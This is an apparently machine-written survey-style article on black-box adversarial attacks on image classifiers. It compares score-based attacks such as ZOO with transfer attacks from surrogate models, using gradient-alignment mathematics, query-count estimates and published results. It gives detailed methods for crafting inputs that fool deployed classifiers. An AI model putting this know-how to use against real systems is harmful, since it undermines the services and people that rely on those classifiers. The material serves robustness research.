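# Score-based and transfer attacks on black-box classifiers, compared by success rate and distortion

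## The two kinds of attack and how they are compared

An adversarial example is an input that someone has altered slightly so that a machine learning model gets it wrong. A black-box attack produces such an input without access to the target model's weights. There are two main kinds of black-box attack on classifiers. In a transfer attack, the attacker alters the input until it fools a different model, then tries it on the target. In a score-based attack, the attacker sends inputs to the target and uses the scores it returns to decide what to change next. Researchers have compared the two since 2017, mostly on image classifiers. Their results depend partly on how they count successes and measure the size of the alteration.

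### What a classifier returns, and what a gradient adds

The target model is the classifier under attack. An image classifier takes in a list of numbers, one for each colour channel of each pixel, and returns a score for each class, usually a probability. Inception-v3, which many of these experiments use, reads images of 299 by 299 pixels in three colours, or 268,203 numbers, and chooses among 1,000 classes. *ZOO* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2017) shows a photograph for which Inception-v3 returned 97.0% for "bagel", 1.15% for "guillotine" and 0.07% for "pretzel".

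The classifier's answer is the class with the highest score, so an attacker only has to make another class score higher than the original. The margin, which is the original class's score minus the highest score among the other classes, measures how far the attacker is from doing this. Many attacks take logarithms of the scores first, because a well-trained network often puts nearly all the probability on one class. For the bagel, the margin in log scores is ln 0.97 − ln 0.0115, or about 4.4. The classifier gives a wrong answer once the margin falls below zero.

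The gradient with respect to the input is a list of slopes, one for each number in the image. Each slope gives the rate at which the margin changes as that number rises. If the slope for one colour value is −2, raising the value by 0.01 lowers the margin by about 0.02. With the whole list in hand, an attacker knows which way to push every pixel at once and which pixels matter most. The fast gradient sign method, one of the earliest attacks, uses only the signs. Kurakin, Goodfellow and colleagues, in *Adversarial Attacks and Defences Competition* (2018), give it as

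x_adv = x + ε · sign(∇ₓJ(x, y))

where J is the loss, a number that grows as the classifier does worse on the true class y. Every number in the image moves by ε in the direction that raises the loss. Such small steps work because there are so many of them. Suppose the slopes of the bagel's margin have an average size of 0.002 and ε is 0.01, on a scale where pixel values run from 0 to 1. The steps together then lower the margin by about 268,203 × 0.002 × 0.01, or 5.4, provided the slopes stay roughly constant over that distance. That is more than enough.

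Computing the exact gradient requires backpropagation, which needs the network's weights. An attacker without them has to find a good direction some other way.

### What the attacker can see

| Attack | What the attacker sees of the target | What the attacker needs |
|---|---|---|
| White-box | Weights, gradients and scores | Full access to the model |
| Score-based | The score of each class | Many queries |
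| Decision-based | Only the winning label | Usually more queries still |
| Transfer | Nothing while crafting the example, or answers to queries that help to train a surrogate | A surrogate model, and usually data like the target's training data |

White-box attacks are the baseline for judging black-box attacks. An attacker with full access to the model can ignore the extra information, so a black-box attack should not do better. If it does, *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye et al., 2019) says that the model's useful gradients are probably obscured and the white-box attack needs improving.

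Many score-based attacks estimate the gradient by querying the model. The attacker submits the image twice, once with a single pixel value raised by a tiny amount h and once with it lowered by h. The difference between the two results, divided by 2h, approximates the slope for that value. Estimating the full gradient takes two queries per pixel value, or 536,406 queries for Inception-v3. Other score-based attacks do not use a gradient. The Square attack, for example, places coloured squares on the image at random and keeps those that reduce the margin.

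A decision-based attacker sees only the predicted label, and most small changes to an image don't change it, so a typical query reveals little. Brendel, Rauber and Bethge (2017) address this in *Decision-Based Adversarial Attacks* with the Boundary Attack, which starts from an image that the target already misclassifies, such as random noise, and moves it step by step towards the original while keeping it misclassified. They argued for studying such attacks because deployed systems rarely reveal scores. Chen and colleagues had taken the opposite view, naming apps that return confidence scores to anyone who submits a picture.

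In a transfer attack, the attacker runs a white-box attack on a surrogate, which is a model they control and use in place of the target, and then submits the resulting examples to the target. This works because different models often make the same mistakes, though not reliably. Kurakin and colleagues report that anywhere from a few percent to almost 100% of the examples also fool the target, depending on the two models and the dataset. The drop in success rate from surrogate to target is called the transferability loss.

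In one kind of transfer attack, the attacker queries the target with a set of inputs and trains a surrogate, called a substitute model, to imitate its answers. Definitions differ on whether a transfer attack may query the target. *BlackboxBench* (Zheng, Yan and colleagues, 2023) defines transfer attacks as working offline, without any interaction with the target, while *Back in Black* (Mahmood and Rathbun, 2021) allows queries. This matters for the 2017 comparison, which tested the score-based attack against a substitute trained with queries. Kurakin and colleagues point out that training a substitute takes a lot of work at the start but little for each new example, whereas a direct attack repeats its work for every image.

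*OTI* (2026), a paper on how easy individual images are to attack, still uses these categories, dividing query attacks into score-based and decision-based attacks and treating transfer attacks separately.

### Goals and distances

An untargeted attack succeeds if the target model gives any wrong class. A targeted attack succeeds only if the model gives the class the attacker chose beforehand. This is harder in principle, since every targeted success would also count as an untargeted one, and the difference in difficulty is large when there are 1,000 classes. The success rate is the share of attacked inputs on which the attack succeeds, but not all papers calculate it over the same set of inputs. In *Benchmarking Adversarial Robustness*, Dong, Fu and colleagues (2019) calculate the untargeted rate only over images that the model classified correctly before the attack, and the targeted rate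 over all test images.

Distortion is the size of the change to the input. Two measures dominate. The L2 norm is ordinary straight-line distance: square the change to each number, add up the squares and take the root. The L-infinity norm is the largest change to any single number. Take an "image" of four numbers and two ways of altering it:

| Change | L2 | L-infinity |
|---|---|---|
| (0.03, −0.04, 0, 0) | 0.05 | 0.04 |
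| (0.03, 0.03, 0.03, 0.03) | 0.06 | 0.03 |

The change to two numbers is the smaller one under L2 and the larger one under L-infinity. The gap widens with image size. An L-infinity limit of 0.05 on Inception-v3 allows an L2 distance of up to 0.05 × √268,203, about 26, while some L2 attacks on the same network work within a limit of 5. Success rates under the two norms are therefore not comparable, even for attacks with the same name.

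Units also need checking, because some papers scale pixel values from 0 to 1 and others from 0 to 255. Brendel and colleagues report the median of the squared L2 distance divided by the number of values in the image, which gives figures below one millionth for untargeted attacks on Inception-v3. Neither norm is a good guide to what people notice. In *Walking on the Edge*, Zhang, Avrithis and colleagues (2019) call distortion a weak measure of imperceptibility and suggest that measuring imperceptibility itself may be as hard as classification.

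### Fixed budget or smallest change

Results take two forms, which correspond to two tasks. In the first task, the attacker must fool the target within a perturbation budget, ε, which is the largest distortion allowed, and the result is a success rate. In the second, the attacker looks for the smallest change that fools the target, and the result is an average distortion. Dong and colleagues classify the 2017 ZOO attack as looking for the smallest L2 change, like the white-box attack by Carlini and Wagner on which it builds. NES and SPSA, two score-based methods published soon afterwards, work within a fixed budget, as do most later score-based attacks. The original claim and much of the later evidence are therefore in different forms.

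An average distortion has a weakness that is easy to overlook. A failed attack has no distortion to report, as Zhang, Avrithis and colleagues (2019), in *Smooth Adversarial Examples*, point out, so the average covers only the successes. If two attacks succeed on different images, their averages describe different sets of images. Here are two invented attacks on the same five images, with the L2 distortion of each success:

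| Image | Attack A | Attack B |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.0 | 1.5 |
| 2 | 1.0 | 1.5 |
| 3 | 2.0 | fails |
| 4 | 5.0 | fails |
| 5 | 6.0 | fails |
| Success rate | 100% | 40% |
| Average over successes | 3.0 | 1.5 |

Attack B is worse on every image, but its average distortion is half of A's because the average leaves out the three hard images, on which B fails. On images 1 and 2, which both attacks fool, A averages 1.0 and B 1.5. Averaging only over successes tends to favour whichever attack fails more often. In the 2017 comparison the transfer attack failed more often, so this effect alone is unlikely to explain ZOO's lower average.

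One remedy is to compare only the images on which both attacks succeed, if the paper gives results for each image. Another is to take the median over all images, counting a failure as an infinitely large distortion. A's median is then 2.0, and B has no finite median because it fails on more than half the images. *Accurate, reliable and fast robustness evaluation* (2019) uses medians, and its graphs leave out any attack that succeeds on fewer than half the images. The most informative option is a curve of the success rate against ε. To draw it for an attack that looks for the smallest change, one only has to count the successes with a distortion of at most ε. If the attack has a fixed budget, one has to search for the smallest budget that works on each image. In the invented example, B's curve never rises above A's.

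A success rate at one budget can also mislead, because the attack that leads at that budget may trail at another. The best evidence comes from rankings of defended models. Scionis, Melis and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Frontiers*, changed the budget from its usual reference value and found that 17 defences on CIFAR-10, a set of small images in ten classes, shifted by at least five places under the L2 norm. Attacks can change places in the same way, which is a reason to distrust a lead at only one budget.

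A success rate means little without a limit on distortion. Carlini and colleagues note that an attack that can change an image without limit should always reach 100%, if necessary by replacing the image with a picture of something else, and they advise reporting distortion for such attacks. Mahmood and Rathbun show how overlooking this can mislead readers. On Inception-v3, the Square attack reached 92.2% within an L2 limit of 5. ZO-ADMM, another score-based attack, reached 98% or 100% (the survey's table and text differ), but its task was easier because its distortion was not limited.

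The same survey records whether each published success rate required a wrong label, a limit on distortion and a limit on queries. The query limit, or query budget, is the largest number of inputs the attacker may submit to the target in one attack. According to the survey, five of the seven score-based attacks it covers included a distortion limit in their definition of success, and none included a query limit.

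### The claim of 2017

Chen and colleagues claimed that an attack that estimates the target's gradient from its scores succeeds far more often, and with less distortion, than a transfer attack from a trained substitute. They attributed the advantage to avoiding transferability loss, since their attack gets its directions from the target rather than from a model that only resembles it.

The success rate, the distortion and the number of queries to the target all matter in each experiment that bears on this claim. The claim covers only the first two, but a score-based attacker uses queries both to succeed and to keep distortion low. Carlini and colleagues mention black-box attacks that need more than 100,000 queries as nothing unusual. A transfer attack from a ready-made surrogate can avoid queries until the attacker submits the finished image. Score-based attacks also differ in how they balance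 queries against success and distortion. NES uses a limited number of queries, and its adversarial examples have higher distortion as a result.

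## Why a surrogate's gradient loses force on the target

If the target's scores change roughly linearly over the distance an attack covers, the loss in transferability depends on the angle between the surrogate's gradient and the target's. The same linear approximation gives the number of score queries needed to match a given surrogate. Measurements on real networks roughly agree with this approximation, except where the scores curve.

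### The loss in a linear approximation

Let m be the target's margin on the original image and g the gradient of that margin. The margin falls fastest when the attacker moves the image directly against g. It then falls by ‖g‖, the L2 norm of the gradient, for each unit of L2 distance, so a white-box attacker needs a distortion of

m / ‖g‖

A transfer attacker moves against the surrogate's gradient instead. Only the part of the movement that lies along g lowers the target's margin, and the rest is wasted. That part is the gradient alignment a, the cosine of the angle between the two gradients. Each unit of distance now lowers the margin by a‖g‖, and the distortion needed rises to

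m / (a‖g‖)

An alignment a of 0.5 between the surrogate's gradient and the target's gradient g doubles the distortion needed to fool the target, and an alignment of 0.1 multiplies it by ten. With a fixed budget ε, the attack fails whenever εa‖g‖ is below the margin m. Demontis, Melis and colleagues (2018) derived the same relation for the loss instead of the margin in *Why Do Adversarial Attacks Transfer?* In this approximation, no surrogate can beat the target's own gradient. A target with small gradients is also harder to fool with any attack.

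Under the L-infinity norm, the attacker moves every number in the image by ε and chooses only the signs. With the target's own signs, the margin falls by ε‖g‖₁, where ‖g‖₁ is the sum of the absolute slopes. With the surrogate's signs, some of the numbers move the wrong way. Let p be the share of ‖g‖₁ that belongs to numbers on which the two gradients have the same sign. The margin then falls by

ε(2p − 1)‖g‖₁

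and the budget needed is m / ((2p − 1)‖g‖₁). A wrong sign on a number with a steep slope costs a lot, and a wrong sign on a number that hardly affects the margin costs almost nothing. If p is one half, the gains and losses cancel.

The same surrogate can transfer poorly under one norm and well under the other. Take a target gradient of (4, −3, 2, 1) and a surrogate gradient of (1, −1, −3, 1). Their cosine is 2/√360, or 0.105, so an L2 transfer attack needs nearly ten times the white-box distortion. The surrogate's largest entry has the wrong sign, and the L2 attack puts most of its distortion there. An L-infinity attack changes every entry by the same amount. The signs match on 8 of the target's 10 units of absolute slope, so p is 0.8 and the attack needs 1/(2p − 1), or about 1.7, times the white-box distortion.

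The bagel photograph is a full-sized image, with a margin of 4.4 and an average slope of 0.002 over 268,203 numbers. If the slopes follow a bell curve, ‖g‖ is about 1.3. A white-box attacker then needs an L2 distortion of 4.4/1.3, or 3.4, while an attacker using a surrogate with an alignment of 0.1 needs 34. Within a distortion limit of 5, the white-box attack lowers the margin by 6.5 and succeeds. The transfer attack lowers it by only 0.65, to 3.75, so the classifier still classifies the image as "bagel". The surrogate would need an alignment of about 0.68 for the transfer attack to succeed within that limit.

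Under L-infinity, ‖g‖₁ is 536 and the white-box attack needs an ε of 0.008, about 2 levels on the 0 to 255 scale. A surrogate with p = 0.55 needs ten times that ε, about 21 levels. At an ε of 0.05, the surrogate succeeds if p is at least 0.58, which is only slightly better than guessing the signs at random, so success at a large ε doesn't show that the surrogate is good.

### How many queries replace a surrogate

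A score-based attacker can measure the slopes of the target itself. *Zeroth-Order Gradient Estimators under Decision-Dependent Noise* (2025) gives the coordinate-wise form of the estimate. For a function f without random noise, here the margin, the slope for number i is

gᵢ ≈ (f(x + h·eᵢ) − f(x − h·eᵢ)) / 2h

where eᵢ is a change of one unit to number i alone. This is the central difference. The forward difference compares the altered image with the original, so it needs one new query per slope instead of two:

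(f(x + h·v) − f(x)) / h

Here v is any unit vector. *On the Convergence of Prior-Guided Zeroth-Order Optimization Algorithms* (Cheng, Wu and Zhu, 2021) shows that the error of the forward difference is at most Lh/2, where L bounds how fast the gradient can change from point to point. If the function's curvature is smooth enough, the error of the central difference shrinks with h², because the effects of curvature on the two sides cancel.

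The attacker cannot make h as small as they like, because computers round numbers. With a slope of 0.002 and an h of 0.0001, the two margins in the central difference differ by only 0.0000004, which is close to the rounding error of the 32-bit arithmetic many networks use.

Measuring all the slopes is expensive, so many attackers measure only some. Suppose the attacker draws q random directions at right angles to each other and measures the slope along each. Cheng and colleagues show that the best use of these measurements is to multiply each direction by its slope and add up the results. This gives the part of g that lies in the space the q directions span. Its expected squared alignment with g is

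q / d

where d is the number of values in the image. The reason is that the squared length of g divides among d perpendicular directions, and a random direction gets a 1/d share on average. Randomly chosen pixel values capture the same average share, which is relevant to ZOO, since it measures one pixel value at a time.

Score queries match a surrogate of alignment a when q/d equals a², or

q = a²d

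For d = 268,203 and a = 0.1, this comes to 2,682 directions. Measuring them takes 2,683 queries with forward differences, including one for the original image, or 5,364 with central differences. The attacker therefore overtakes the surrogate after measuring 1% of the directions. Doubling the alignment takes four times as many directions, and an alignment of 0.5 takes about 67,000.

Attackers can reduce the number of random directions they need by searching a smaller space. For example, they can choose changes to a 32 by 32 colour image, which has 3,072 numbers, and enlarge each change to full size. Let s be the share of the squared length of g that lies in this smaller space. Then q random directions within it give an expected squared alignment of sq/3,072, so matching a surrogate of alignment a takes 3,072a²/s directions. If s and a are both 0.1, the attacker needs 307 directions instead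 of 2,682.

The smaller space also limits alignment to √s, or 0.32 in this case, even after the attacker measures all 3,072 directions. Cheng and colleagues point out that a restricted search cannot converge to the best solution. The table uses the bagel example, with a margin of 4.4 and a gradient norm of 1.3.

| Source of the direction | Directions measured | Alignment | L2 distortion needed |
|---|---|---|---|
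| Target's own gradient (white-box) | none | 1 | 3.4 |
| Surrogate | none | 0.1 | 34 |
| Scores, all 268,203 dimensions | 2,682 | 0.1 | 34 |
| Scores, all 268,203 dimensions | 26,820 | 0.32 | 11 |
| Scores, 3,072 dimensions with s = 0.1 | 307 | 0.1 | 34 |
| Scores, 3,072 dimensions with s = 0.1 | 3,072 | 0.32 | 11 |

The saving depends entirely on s. A randomly chosen space of 3,072 dimensions would hold about 1.1% of the squared gradient, and the break-even number would again be 2,682. If s is below 0.01, the attacker cannot reach an alignment of 0.1 in the smaller space. Enlarged small images work well only if much of the target's gradient varies smoothly across the picture.

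These counts are for one estimate of the gradient, and most attacks take many steps, but the attacker doesn't need a good estimate at each step. In the bounds that Cheng and colleagues prove, the total number of queries does not depend on the number used per step, because steps that use fewer queries make proportionally less progress. The proof assumes a smooth, convex function, and a classifier's margin is not convex, so the result is only a guide here. Some attacks also add a surrogate's gradient to the directions they measure.

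### Knowing when to stop

A score-based attacker can also measure the attack's progress with each query, an advantage that would remain even if the surrogate's gradient were fairly good. In the Square attack, as Mahmood and Rathbun describe it, the attacker stops once the target gives the desired label. The attacker can then reduce the distortion by testing the point halfway back to the original image and repeating this on whichever half contains the boundary. Ten such queries locate the boundary to within a thousandth of the original distance.

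A pure transfer attacker has to choose the size of the change without knowing m, g or a. A change that is too small fails, so the attacker errs on the large side. Demontis and colleagues recommend this, and their attacks use the whole budget to make the surrogate as confident as possible in the wrong answer, because such examples transfer better than those that barely cross the surrogate's boundary.

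Tramèr, Papernot and colleagues (2017), in *The Space of Transferable Adversarial Examples*, measured distances that show how much of an adversarial change can be unnecessary. On MNIST, a set of small grey images of handwritten digits, the surrogate's boundary lay at an average L2 distance of 1.64 along the adversarial direction, and the surrogate's and target's boundaries were 0.32 apart. A change of about 2 would therefore be enough on average, but the attack used 5. When the target had been trained on adversarial examples (adversarial training), the gap between the boundaries grew to 0.63, and a change of 5 was still much larger than needed.

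The required distortion also varies from image to image. *Delving into Transferable Adversarial Examples and Black-box Attacks* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2016) moved each of 100 ImageNet photographs along the gradient of VGG-16 until both that network and ResNet-152 misclassified it. The hardest photograph needed a distortion of about 81, measured as the root mean square change per pixel value on the 0 to 255 scale, which is the L2 norm divided by √d. A transfer attacker who wants to fool the target on every photograph has to allow that much distortion for all of them, while an attacker who gets feedback from the target can stop earlier on the others.

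Knowing when to stop does not require scores, since the label shows whether an attack has succeeded. A transfer attacker who can submit several versions of each example gets much of the same benefit. Comparing an attack that uses feedback with a single attempt without feedback therefore does not separate the benefit of a better direction from the benefit of knowing when to stop.

A binary search along the surrogate's gradient can also miss the smallest distortion that fools the target. For one photograph, Liu and colleagues found four separate ranges of distortion along VGG-16's gradient that fooled ResNet-152, with correct classifications in between, so they searched in small steps.

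### Gradients of ImageNet models

Liu and colleagues also measured how closely the gradients of different networks align. They compared five networks (ResNet-50, ResNet-101, ResNet-152, VGG-16 and GoogLeNet) on 100 photographs that all five classified correctly. For each pair of networks, the average cosine between their gradients was between 0.01 and 0.04. Even among the three ResNets, which differ mainly in depth, it was only 0.03 or 0.04.

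Liu and colleagues call these gradients almost orthogonal, but they are still more closely aligned than random directions would be. In an image with 268,203 numbers, a random direction typically has an alignment of about 0.002 with the target's gradient. The surrogates' alignment was roughly 5 to 20 times higher. By the formula a²d, score queries would still match that alignment after only 27 to 429 directions.

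With alignments this low, the linear account predicts that transfer needs 25 to 100 times the white-box distortion. Attacks that barely fool the surrogate should almost never transfer, and much larger changes sometimes should. Liu and colleagues observed this pattern for untargeted attacks:

| Change to the image | Distortion | Other networks fooled |
|---|---|---|
| Optimised on one surrogate, small | 1.2 to 1.6 | 0% to 16% |
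| Optimised on one surrogate, large | about 23 | 61% to 95% |
| Single step along the surrogate's gradient | about 23 | 75% to 93% |
| Random noise | about 24 | 14% to 33% |

The small changes fooled the surrogate every time. Most examples transferred at 15 to 19 times that distortion, somewhat less than the formula predicts. The true ratio may be higher, because the small changes were not necessarily the smallest that would fool the surrogate.

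Noise at a distortion of 23 already fools the networks on 14% to 33% of the photographs, so part of the success at that distortion has nothing to do with shared directions. In *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses*, Wang, Zheng and colleagues (2026) similarly argue that high untargeted success at the widely used L-infinity budget of 16/255 may show only that the attack has damaged the picture, and they use 4/255 as their main test.

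Targeted attacks hardly transferred. At a distortion of about 23, the other networks gave the attacker's chosen label for 0% to 4% of the photographs. Raising the distortion to 31 increased the highest rate to 5%. Wang and colleagues also report nearly 0% success for most targeted transfer attacks at 4/255.

The linear account partly explains this. The margin to a chosen class is usually larger than the margin to the nearest wrong class. For the bagel photograph, "guillotine" is 4.4 behind in log scores and "pretzel" is 7.2 behind. The attacker must also put the chosen class ahead of every other class. An untargeted attack that strays from its intended direction may still succeed by reaching some other wrong class, but a targeted attack that does so fails.

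Liu and colleagues show that a gradient step can reach few classes. For one photograph, they mapped the plane containing VGG-16's gradient and a random direction, and no network gave more than 21 of the 1,000 labels across the whole plane. Still, when an example made on VGG-16 fooled two networks, both gave the same wrong label 13% to 40% of the time.

Crafting examples on several surrogates at once helped considerably. Liu and colleagues optimised each example on four networks and tried it on the fifth:

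| Network held out | Targeted success, distortion about 30 | Untargeted success, distortion about 17 |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-152 | 38% | 100% |
| ResNet-101 | 43% | 99% |
| ResNet-50 | 46% | 98% |
| VGG-16 | 24% | 94% |
| GoogLeNet | 11% | 95% |

In the linear account, averaging gradients should help because the parts specific to each network partly cancel. If four surrogates each have an alignment of 0.03 with the target and with each other, their average has an alignment of about 0.057 with the target. That would nearly halve the distortion needed, but it seems too small a change to explain the jump in targeted success.

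Liu and colleagues' single-step results support this. One targeted step along the ensemble's gradient produced the chosen label about 1% of the time, no better than a step along one surrogate's gradient. The large gain came only with 100 rounds of optimisation. The repeated search seems to find perturbed images that several networks misclassify in the same way, and the gradients at the original image give little indication of where these are.

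### Shared directions and simpler surrogates

Tramèr and colleagues explain why transfer improves so quickly with distortion. They prove that at most 1/α² mutually perpendicular directions, rounded down, can each have an alignment of at least α with a given gradient. A direction succeeds within a budget ε if its alignment is at least m/(ε‖g‖), so the number of perpendicular directions that can succeed is

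(ε‖g‖ / m)²

In the bagel example, this gives 2 directions at an L2 budget of 5 and 100 at a budget of 34. Doubling the budget quadruples the number of directions, and the surrogate's gradient becomes much more likely to point in a useful one.

In tests on MNIST with an L2 budget of 5 and two fully connected networks, an average of 44 perpendicular directions fooled the surrogate, and 25 of these also fooled the target. Random mixtures of the directions found fooled the surrogate 99% of the time and the target 89%. With two convolutional networks, which are more common for images, the averages fell to 15 directions for the surrogate and 2 for the target, though random mixtures still fooled the target 63% of the time.

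Demontis and colleagues tested alignment more directly by training six kinds of classifier, each in a simpler and a more complex version, to tell handwritten eights from nines. The surrogates and targets learned from separate sets of 5,900 images, and the attacker made no queries. For each pair whose gradients they could compute, they divided the target's error under the transfer attack by its error under the white-box attack. Under the linear account, this ratio should rise with alignment, and the two were significantly correlated. They found the same correlation in a test on Android malware.

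They also found that simpler surrogates transferred better on average. A strongly regularised model, one whose training penalises complicated solutions, has a smoother loss that changes less when the training data change, so its gradient is more likely to resemble another model's. This held for most surrogates even with only a fifth of the training data. A simpler target, however, has smaller gradients than a more complex one of the same type and is harder to fool.

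These experiments used two classes and small inputs, and several of the models were linear, so the linear account should do well there. *The Scissors Effect* (Jiang and Chen, 2026) reports a similar benefit from smoother surrogates for ImageNet networks. At an L-infinity budget of 16/255, examples from a standard ResNet-50 fooled four other networks 44.0% of the time on average, compared with 76.0% for examples from an adversarially trained ResNet-50. These rates include images that the targets misclassified anyway.

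Strengthening this kind of training does not always improve transfer. When Jiang and Chen varied its strength and attacked a single target, transfer success rose from 41.2% for the standard surrogate to 88.4% at the weakest setting, then fell to 44.4% at the strongest.

### Where the linear account fails

If the target's margin were linear, moving with its gradient would never produce a wrong answer, because each step would make the network more certain of the correct class. When Liu and colleagues tried this with VGG-16 on the photograph they mapped, it also led to a wrong answer, and much sooner than moving in a random direction did. They attribute this to the gradient changing sharply as the distortion grows.

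A linear classifier would also have far fewer directions that lead to a nearby boundary than real networks do. With ten classes, it has only nine flat boundaries between the correct class and the others. An attacker who repeatedly takes the direction to the nearest boundary, always at right angles to the earlier ones, would run out after nine. Paiton, Schultheiss and colleagues (2026) ran this search on 100 CIFAR-10 images in *The geometry of neural network decision boundaries* and found that the distance to the boundary grew slowly and smoothly over the first 50 directions. A surrogate's direction can therefore miss the target's gradient and still lead to a nearby boundary, which makes transfer easier than the cosine suggests. Adversarial training flattened the boundaries, so the linear formula should work better on adversarially trained targets.

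Alignment at the original image can also be a poor guide to which attack will transfer. Jiang and Chen studied a common technique that randomly resizes the image at each step of a transfer attack. Resizing raised the success rate of attacks from the standard surrogate by 14.6 percentage points and lowered that of attacks from the adversarially trained one by 10.3. It changed sign alignment at the original image by at most a few thousandths on average, and these changes did not predict on which images the outcome changed. Alignment averaged over the whole path of the attack did predict this for all eight pairs of models, but only weakly (median correlation 0.22).

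Higher gradient alignment along the attack's path doesn't guarantee better transfer either. In *Bridging Digital Deception and Physical Fidelity* (2026), a study of attacks on radar signal classifiers, one attack's gradients agreed better with the targets' than another's did at almost every later step, yet the first attack transferred less well.

*FlyHack* (2026) reports a more extreme case in a comparison of models of the fruit fly's visual system with small convolutional networks. Convolutional networks of the same size had an average gradient cosine of −0.08, yet half the attacks transferred between them at a fixed budget. This evidence is weak because it rests on 24 trials, and an average near zero can hide some pairs with positive alignment.

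The linear account can also overestimate transfer. Tramèr and colleagues built a variant of MNIST on which adversarial examples did not transfer between a linear and a quadratic model, although both models were accurate and easy to attack directly.

Curvature also affects score-based attacks, because an estimated gradient soon becomes inaccurate as the image changes. Jiang and Chen compared gradients at an image with gradients at random points nearby, where no pixel value differed by more than 1/255. The average cosine was 0.98 for the adversarially trained ResNet-50, 0.64 for the standard one and 0.36 for Swin-B, a transformer network. Even a perfect estimate of a standard network's gradient is therefore reliable only over a short distance, so a score-based attacker has to keep measuring. Matching the surrogate takes a²d queries for a single step.

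## ZOO against a trained substitute, 2017

The 2017 experiments compared ZOO with a white-box attack and with transfer attacks from a trained substitute. ZOO nearly matched the white-box attack and did far better than the transfer attacks. But the substitute's training started from only 150 images and ZOO made many more queries, so the comparison is weak evidence about transfer attacks in general.

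### Training a substitute from labels

*Practical Black-Box Attacks against Machine Learning* (Papernot, Jha and colleagues, 2016) introduced the substitute method. The attacker can submit images to the target but sees only the predicted label, and has no large training set. The attacker collects a few images, such as ten of each digit, uses the target to label them, and trains the substitute network on the labeled images.

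The attacker then enlarges the training set. For each image x with label y, they add a new image

x + λ · sign(∇ₓF_y(x))

where F_y is the substitute's score for class y and λ is the step size, usually 0.1. The target labels the new images and the attacker trains the substitute again. This procedure, Jacobian-based data augmentation, puts the new images where the substitute's output changes fastest, which helps it learn the target's boundaries. Papernot and colleagues also tried images of random noise, but substitutes learned nothing useful from them.

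Each round of augmentation doubles the training set, so n starting images and ρ rounds take n·2^ρ queries, or 6,400 for 100 images and six rounds. An attack on a digit classifier hosted by Amazon cut this to 2,000 by augmenting only a random sample of the images in later rounds and periodically reversing the sign of the step. The share of adversarial examples that fooled the classifier fell only from 96.8% to 95.7%.

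The main test was a digit classifier that the company MetaMind had trained and hosted. It misclassified 84.2% of the examples that the fast gradient sign method produced, at an ε of 0.3, on a substitute whose training started from 150 MNIST images. It also misclassified 78.7% of the examples from a second substitute, which started from 100 digits that the researchers drew on a laptop trackpad. The first substitute recognised only 81% of the test digits and the second only 67%, so a substitute can produce examples that fool the target even when it is not accurate.

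Papernot and colleagues also checked whether the substitutes' gradients had the same signs as the target's. A statistical test rejected independence for all nine architectures, and the signs agreed most often near the centre of the image, where the digit is. However, the test statistic was lowest for the substitute whose examples transferred best, so it was a poor guide to transfer.

### The objective

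ZOO takes its objective from the white-box attack of Carlini and Wagner (2016), in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*. To make the classifier choose class t with a small L2 change to the original image x₀, the attacker minimises

‖x − x₀‖² + c · f(x)

f(x) = max( maxᵢ≠ₜ Zᵢ(x) − Zₜ(x), −κ )

The Zᵢ are logits, the raw outputs that the network converts into probabilities. The first term is the squared distortion. The second measures how far the logit for class t is below the largest other logit, and c sets the balance between the two terms. The attack rarely succeeds if c is too small, but if c is too large, the second term dominates and the image is distorted more than necessary. Carlini and Wagner therefore search for the smallest c that works. They write each pixel value as (tanh w + 1)/2, which keeps it between 0 and 1, and adjust w with Adam, a standard optimisation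 method.

The constant κ sets the confidence. When κ is 0, f stops falling as soon as the logit of class t equals that of its nearest rival. When κ is 20, f keeps falling until the logit of class t exceeds its nearest rival's by 20, which makes class t e²⁰ (about 485 million) times as probable as that rival.

A black-box attacker cannot read the logits, so Chen and colleagues used the logarithms of the probabilities Fᵢ instead:

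f(x) = max( maxᵢ≠ₜ log Fᵢ(x) − log Fₜ(x), −κ )

Apart from rounding, this is the same as the original objective. A network computes Fᵢ as exp(Zᵢ) divided by the sum of exp(Zⱼ) over all classes, so log Fᵢ equals Zᵢ minus the log of that sum. The sum is the same for every class, so its log cancels when one class's log score is subtracted from another's.

Plain probabilities would have worked much worse. When Carlini and Wagner used the difference in probabilities in their white-box attack on MNIST, the attack reached a randomly chosen class only 44% to 74% of the time, depending on how they kept pixel values in range. With the difference in logits, it succeeded every time.

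For untargeted attacks, Chen and colleagues used the log score of the original class minus the highest log score among the other classes, again with a floor of −κ.

### The search

ZOO estimates slopes with central differences, using an h of 0.0001. In each iteration, it picks 128 of the image's pixel values at random, estimates their slopes with 256 queries, and changes all 128, without measuring the whole gradient first.

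Adam sets the size of each change. For every number i, ZOO keeps a running average Mᵢ of the estimated slope ĝᵢ and a running average vᵢ of its square:

Mᵢ ← 0.9 Mᵢ + 0.1 ĝᵢ

vᵢ ← 0.999 vᵢ + 0.001 ĝᵢ²

change to number i = −η · M̂ᵢ / √(v̂ᵢ + 10⁻⁸)

M̂ᵢ and v̂ᵢ are the two averages, corrected for starting at zero, and η is the step size. When ZOO first updates a number, M̂ᵢ equals ĝᵢ and v̂ᵢ equals ĝᵢ², so the number moves by almost exactly η unless the slope is tiny. Only the sign of the estimate matters in this first update, so small errors in the estimate do little harm.

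A second version, ZOO-Newton, also estimates the curvature for each number by comparing the two altered images with the unaltered one. It divides the slope by the curvature to choose the step. The curvature estimates need only one extra query per iteration, because all 128 share the unaltered image.

In a full run of 3,000 iterations, ZOO updates each of the 784 values in an MNIST image about 490 times. In a run of 1,000 iterations on CIFAR-10, it updates each of an image's 3,072 values about 42 times. The white-box attack updates every value in each of its 1,000 iterations.

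An Inception-v3 input image has 268,203 values, too many for this approach, so ZOO searches for a 32 by 32 colour change and enlarges it to full size. If 32 by 32 is too restrictive, ZOO converts the change found so far to 64 by 64, and later to 128 by 128, and continues searching from there. Chen and colleagues call this a hierarchical attack.

In the larger spaces, ZOO also uses importance sampling. It divides the image into 8 by 8 regions, finds the largest change so far in each, and picks coordinates with probability proportional to that change. This directs queries towards the main object and away from the corners and edges.

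### Results on MNIST and CIFAR-10

The target networks had the same architectures as Carlini and Wagner's, each with four convolutional layers. Chen and colleagues ran untargeted attacks on 200 random test images from each dataset and targeted attacks on 100 images, trying to turn each of the 100 into all nine other classes. They ran ZOO and the white-box attack with up to nine values of c and stopped a run early if the loss had not fallen for 100 iterations.

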